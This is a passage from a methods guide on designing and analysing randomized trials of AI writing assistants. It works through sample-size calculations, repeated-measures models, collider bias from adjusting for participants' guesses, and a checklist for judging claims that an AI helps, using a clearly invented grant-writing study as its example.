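| After the first real task | Ask for ratings of the assistant, a guess about which model it is, and the reason for the guess. |
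| Every Friday | Ask the same few rating questions. Let the software record use. |
| Third and fourth weeks | Have volunteers write an application with the assistant each week, for blinded graders to score. |
| Last day | Repeat the guess. Offer a choice between another month of access and a small gift card. |
| Four weeks later | Ask for another unaided application, and check who still uses an assistant. |

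The researchers should prepare several applications of similar difficulty and give them in a random order, so that an easy one doesn't always fall in the last week. Two late measurements are better than one because the final week can be unusual, as the jump in sadness on the last Friday suggests. Comparing the two rounds of guesses shows whether more volunteers worked out which model they had as the month went on.

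Keeping the assistant means giving up the gift card, so the choice costs a participant something, unlike a rating. The choice measures how much she wants the assistant, but she may want it because she enjoys it, so the graders' scores are needed to measure whether it improves her work. The unaided application afterwards shows whether she has learned anything or has come to rely on the assistant.

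Within a few days, the charity should send everyone who stops a short message asking why they stopped and how useful they found the assistant, and pay them for answering. It should also invite them to write the later applications, even if they no longer use the assistant. Many won't reply, so the charity can pick some of those people at random and try harder to reach them, by telephone and with a larger payment. Fifteen answers from a random sample of 20 are better evidence about the people who left than 15 answers from whoever was willing to write back.

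## Sample size, analysis and reading the result

A month-long study yields many scores from each person, and researchers should decide how many people to recruit and how to analyse the scores before the study begins. In a hypothetical study, writers draft grant applications in 20 sessions over four weeks. Researchers randomly assign each writer a strong or a weak language model in the same chat window and, independently, a page that describes the model as new or as old. Trained graders who know neither assignment score every draft from 0 to 100, and this blind score is the main outcome. Writers also rate the assistant's usefulness from 1 to 7 after each session.

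### How many writers

Suppose the strong model is worth its price if it raises scores by 3 points, and that scores for single drafts have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference to detect is then 0.3 standard deviations. If the models are equally good, the researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a result that looks like a difference (the *significance threshold*). If the true difference is 3 points, they want an 80 percent chance of detecting it (the study's *power*). The number of writers they need with each model is

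n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175,

where 1.96 corresponds to the threshold and 0.84 to the power. That makes 350 writers in all, or about 88 in each of the four groups. The same 350 people also serve for the comparison between "new" and "old", so varying the description requires no extra writers.

A study with two equal groups needs about 1,400 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 when nothing better is known, but many studies are too small to detect even that reliably. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 participants split evenly, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference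 of 0.53. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model coach, had 54 participants, and its researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only differences of 0.78 or more between groups.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 30 writers per model, a difference has to exceed 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant favourable result overstates it by at least two thirds.

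For new claims about AI, the guidelines propose a threshold of 0.5 percent, because early studies in a young field can set precedents. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large studies registered in advance. If researchers tested 200 useless assistants, about ten would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance, and half of those would appear harmful. Only about one would pass the 0.5 percent threshold. Using the stricter threshold changes 1.96 in the formula to 2.81, so the study needs 296 writers per model, or 592 in all.

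The interaction, which measures how much more the strong model adds for writers who think it is new, is harder to estimate. It combines four group averages, and each brings its own error. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives the variance as

σ₁₁²/n₁₁ + σ₁₀²/n₁₀ + σ₀₁²/n₀₁ + σ₀₀²/n₀₀,

where each σ² is the variance of scores within a group and each n is the number of people in it. One small group is therefore enough to spoil the estimate. Even with equal groups, the variance is four times that of the comparison between models, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 1,400 writers. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the study needs 16 times as many people as for the main effect, which is the rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

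How large an interaction to expect depends on its shape, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains. The formula gives these totals for three possibilities:

| Strong model's advantage if described as new | Advantage if described as old | Interaction | Writers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −3 points | 6 points | 350 |
| 3 points | none | 3 points | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 5,600 |

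The last row is the most plausible for a writing assistant, since a good suggestion still helps someone who expected little. According to *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026), researchers often choose a sample that suits the main effect and then report smaller effects from the same data. In the invented study, the researchers can't recruit 5,600 writers, so they state in advance that they will treat the interaction as exploratory.

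### Twenty scores from each writer

So far the calculation assumes one score per writer. Averaging several scores removes some of the luck of a single session, such as a tired evening or an easy topic, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between good and poor writers. If any two of a person's k scores have the same correlation ρ, the variance of the person's average, relative to that of a single score, is

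[1 + (k − 1) × ρ] ÷ k.

With 20 sessions and a correlation of 0.6, the multiplier is (1 + 19 × 0.6) ÷ 20 = 0.62, so the study needs 0.62 × 350, or about 217 writers. At the 0.5 percent threshold, it needs about 367.

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from the first few sessions. Five sessions would reduce the sample to 238, and no number of sessions would reduce it below 210. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* reports a similar pattern in data from a rheumatology trial, where three measurements cut the necessary sample by 21 percent on average and five by 27 percent. If the correlation is 0.85, because the same people nearly always write the best drafts, 20 sessions reduce the sample only from 350 writers to about 300. The researchers should therefore estimate the correlation in a pilot study before relying on the smaller sample.

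Collecting one unaided draft from each writer before the assignment can reduce the number of writers needed by more than the last 15 sessions do. If the draft's score has a correlation of 0.4 with each later score, adjusting for it removes another 0.4² = 0.16 from the relative variance. That lowers the relative variance to 0.46 and the number of writers needed to 161. This adjustment is safe because writers finish the draft before they get the model, so the model can't have affected it.

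The later sessions are still useful because they show whether an effect lasts. Comparing a person's first five scores with their last five cancels out that person's writing ability. With 217 writers, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.5-point change in the gap between the models, which is half the average gap it was designed to detect. This calculation assumes that scores a month apart are as closely related as scores a day apart. They probably aren't, so the real study would be less sensitive.

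Treating the 217 writers' 4,340 scores as independent pieces of evidence would be a serious error. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* discusses this error, which is called *pseudoreplication*. Here it would make the margin of error about three and a half times too small. If the two models were equally good, the analysis would show a significant difference 58 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

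The simplest remedy is to compute one average per writer and compare the averages. Muhammad (2023), in *Guidelines for repeated measures statistical analysis approaches with basic science research considerations*, recommends analyses that include every observation instead. A *mixed model* does so while allowing for the fact that some scores come from the same person:

score = α + β·M + γ·D + δ·M·D + τ·t + θ·M·t + u + e.

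M is +½ for the strong model and −½ for the weak one, and D is +½ for "new" and −½ for "old". The session number t counts from the middle of the study. With this coding, β is the average advantage of the strong model, γ is the effect of the description and δ is the interaction. τ is the general trend over the sessions, and θ is how much the strong model's advantage grows or shrinks over them. The term u is how far a writer is consistently above or below the others, and e is the random variation in a single session. Since people improve at different rates, the researchers should let each writer have a separate trend. Otherwise the estimate of θ will look more precise than it is.

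### Analysis by assigned group

The main analysis should keep every writer in their randomly assigned group, including those who stopped using the assistant. Suppose the weak and strong models help equally well and each goes to 100 writers, 80 who average 70 points and 20 who average 50. Both groups then average 66. If the 20 poorer writers stop using the weak model but keep using the strong one, an analysis of regular users compares 70 with 66, and the weak model seems better. Researchers can estimate the effect of actual use in an additional analysis, as with people who secretly used AI.

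Say that the invented study, with 217 writers, gives these results:

| Comparison | Difference | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blind score, strong model minus weak | 2.8 points | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Blind score, "new" minus "old" | 0.4 points | −1.7 to 2.5 |
| Blind score, interaction | 1.6 points | −2.6 to 5.8 |
| Usefulness rating, strong model minus weak | 0.1 of a point | −0.2 to 0.4 |
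| Usefulness rating, "new" minus "old" | 0.5 of a point | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Chance alone would produce a difference of 2.8 points or more between equally good models about 0.9 percent of the time. The result passes the 5 percent threshold but not the stricter one, so it is "suggestive" under the guidelines.

The strong model's advantage is 3.6 points (interval 0.6 to 6.6) among writers told that their model was new, and 2.0 points (interval −1.0 to 5.0) among those told that it was old. The interaction is the difference between these advantages, 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. So although only the first interval excludes zero, the result doesn't show that the strong model helps only people who believe in it.

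Statisticians have argued about such cases since 1935. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, Jerzy Neyman warned that the effects within each group can be quite different from the average effect even when the interaction isn't significant. Frank Yates replied that nobody had claimed they were identical, and that Neyman had exaggerated the problem. Both points apply here. The best-supported estimate is 2.8 points, but it averages over two descriptions of the model, and a charity that introduces the strong model will give its volunteers only one. If the charity mainly wants the figure for people who think the model is new, the researchers should plan for that comparison, which needs twice as many writers as the average does.

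A study that hid the model's age from everyone couldn't supply that figure. *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials* (Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a dental trial in which children didn't know which treatment they had. Tooth decay stopped in 56 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other, an effect of 10 percentage points for children who don't know their treatment. Without further assumptions, the trial puts no limits on the effect for children who do know.

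### When no difference was found

The description changed blind scores by 0.4 points. The interval includes both zero and an effect of 2.5 points, so belief may still have affected the work. No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can use an *equivalence test* to test whether it is too small to matter. Lakens (2017) explains the method for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

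They first set the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a true effect of −2 or lower and one against a true effect of +2 or higher. If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they can claim that the effect is negligible. In practice, they check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. Here it runs from −1.4 to 2.2, so they narrowly fail to support that claim. The study has not shown that belief affects the work, but it has not ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

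Showing equivalence usually takes a larger sample. The study would need about 530 writers to have an 80 percent chance of passing this test if the description truly has no effect. The researchers also have to set the limit before they see the results, and justify it by how much a difference of that size would matter to someone. The same data would easily pass with a limit of 5 points, but few charities would call 5 points negligible.

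### Adjusting for what people came to believe

At the end of the study, the researchers ask the writers which model they thought they had. Comparing only writers who gave the same answer, to hold their beliefs equal, can mislead as badly as leaving out those who guessed correctly, because a guess can depend on both the model and the writer's own skill.

Suppose each model goes to 100 writers, half of them skilled. With the weak model, skilled writers score 70 and the others 50. The strong model adds 4 points for everyone. People whose drafts go well tend to guess that they had the strong model. With the strong model, all 50 skilled writers and 25 of the others guess "strong". With the weak model, only 25 writers do, all of them skilled.

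| Writers who guessed | Average with the strong model | Average with the weak model | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 67.3 (50 skilled, 25 others) | 70.0 (25 skilled) | −2.7 |
| "Weak" | 54.0 (25 others) | 56.7 (25 skilled, 50 others) | −2.7 |
| Either | 64.0 | 60.0 | +4.0 |

The strong model helps every writer, yet it appears to harm them when the analysis compares people who made the same guess. In the first row, the strong model's average includes less skilled writers who guessed "strong" only because the model had helped them, and they are compared with skilled writers who did well without that help. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, which arises here because model and skill both affect the guess, the variable that the analysis holds constant. Controlling for the guess in a regression creates the same problem.

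Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, produced a similar reversal in a simulated drug trial. They were responding to an analysis, presented in 2024 to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration, that split patients by whether they believed they had received the drug MDMA. Patients' guesses about which treatment they received often depend on their results. In the trial reported in *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, researchers asked patients the reasons for their guesses. Of the 26 who correctly guessed that they had the placebo, 20 cited a lack of improvement, alone or together with few or no side effects.

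Adjusting for people's guesses can make sense when they guess from something unrelated to the benefit. In *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) proposed resampling the data so that only half of the guesses are right, as they would be in a perfectly blinded trial. They simulated trials of a drug that had no effect of its own, but whose side effects revealed who was taking it and raised those patients' hopes. An ordinary analysis found a false effect in 78 percent of these trials, and the adjusted analysis found one in 3 percent. But the simulated patients never guessed from how well they felt. When applied to the writers in the table, the method turns the true gain of 4 points into a loss of 2.7. Loewinger and colleagues also show that this kind of rebalancing can give an effect the wrong sign. The adjustment is a poor choice for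 chatbot studies because users learn which model they have largely from the quality of its help.

Anthropomorphism raises the same problem if the researchers measure it after use. A model that writes better may also seem more human, and writers who enjoy the work may see more of a mind in it. Comparing only writers who found their model equally human would then mean comparing different kinds of people. The researchers can ask before the assignment how far each writer tends to see machines as human, but the question may prompt writers to look for human traits. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off. In one design it considers, researchers randomly assign people to get the question before or after, so that they can see whether the timing matters.

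Dropping writers who fail a question about the description is also risky. It can undo the random assignment, and, as Nakamura and Imai (2026) point out in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, people can pass by luck or fail despite understanding. In one experiment they reanalyse, people read tips for spotting false news. About 82 percent passed each of three comprehension questions but only 66 percent passed all three, and the estimated share who had understood the tips was higher than 66 percent. Their method can use three imperfect checks to estimate the effect among people who understood. It assumes, among other things, that among these people, those who fail one check by accident are no more likely than the rest to fail the next.

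### Claims about why a model helped

Because the researchers assigned the models at random, a difference in trust between the groups is an effect of the model. This doesn't show that the strong model improved the drafts because writers trusted it more, since trust itself wasn't assigned at random. Writers whose first session went well may both trust the model more and write better afterwards, even if trust contributes nothing.

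Loewinger and colleagues describe what a sound claim would require. The quantity of interest is the *controlled direct effect*, the difference between the models if everyone had the same expectation e:

average of Y(strong, e) − average of Y(weak, e).

If a study assigned only the model, researchers who want to estimate its effect apart from users' expectations have to measure everything that influences both those expectations and the results. That includes things the model itself has changed, such as how the first session went. An ordinary regression with expectation as an extra variable doesn't give the right answer, and no test can confirm that the list of influences is complete. *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding* (2026) applies similar methods to two drug trials that hadn't measured whether patients knew their treatment. It uses other variables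 as stand-ins for that knowledge, which requires further assumptions.

Assigning the description at random is more convincing but doesn't fully solve the problem. A page that calls a model new raises hopes by different amounts in different people. Over 20 sessions, expectation and help also affect each other. A good draft makes the writer more hopeful, so she puts more work into the next one, which then turns out better. Loewinger and colleagues suggest assigning the message again at later points in a study. In the invented study, the researchers could randomly choose at session 11 who is told that their model is now out of date. They could then see how a change of belief affects people who already know the model well.

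### What each pattern of results permits

| Pattern | What the researchers can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind scores and users' ratings are both higher with the strong model | The strong model improves the work, and users rate it as more useful | Whether they do so because the work is better, and whether either model beats working alone |
| Only the ratings are higher | Users prefer the strong model, perhaps because it saves effort or is pleasanter | Whether the work is equally good, unless an equivalence test supports that |
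| Only the blind scores are higher | The strong model improves the work, but the ratings don't reveal it | Whether people would choose this model or keep using it |
| Ratings follow the description, whichever model people have | The ratings contain an expectation effect | Whether "new" raised them or "old" lowered them, and whether belief also changed the work |
| The strong model's advantage shrinks over the sessions | A one-day study would have overstated the later benefit | Whether the novelty wore off or users of the weak model caught up |

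The invented results combine the third and fourth patterns. The strong model probably improved the drafts, but volunteers gave higher usefulness ratings to whichever model was described as "new". A charity that chose between the models by asking its volunteers would in effect be choosing based on how the models were described.

The last pattern can occur together with any of the others. Say the strong model's advantage in blind scores averaged 4 points over the first five sessions and 2 over the last five. The average of 2.8 is correct for the whole month, but a charity planning for a year should give more weight to the 2. Part of the change may come from the other group, as in the trial of warm and cold chatbots, because writers with the weak model may have learned to write better drafts or to get more out of a poor assistant.

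### Ten questions about a claim that an AI helps

The guidelines suggest restating any such claim in one sentence that names the people and the task, what was randomly assigned, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the study in which Nadgir and colleagues reran published code, that sentence would be "Among five of the paper's authors, working on 20 papers for up to three hours each, sessions without an AI agent lasted about twice as long as sessions with one." This claim is only about time. The team had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so it couldn't say whether those made with the agent were more often correct, and with five people it couldn't tell whether the agent helps equally in every field.

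| Question | Answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Who judged that people did better? | Only the users themselves |
| 2. What did the comparison group have? | Less time, training or attention as well as no AI |
| 3. Who decided which people got the AI? | The people themselves, or their managers |
| 4. What did participants believe about the system? | One group heard that it was advanced, and nobody varied or recorded beliefs |
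| 5. Who knew which condition the work came from? | The graders, or participants who had a stake in the result |
| 6. When did the researchers choose the main outcome? | After seeing the data, or they don't say |
| 7. How large is the effect, and how uncertain? | The report gives only "significant", or treats "not significant" as proof of no difference |
| 8. How many people took part, as opposed to how many measurements? | A few dozen people, with thousands of their responses counted as independent |
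| 9. Whom did the analysis leave out, and what did it adjust for? | People who quit or guessed their condition, or trust measured after use |
| 10. How far does the claim go beyond the study? | One session with one model supports a claim about AI at work in general, and nobody has repeated it |
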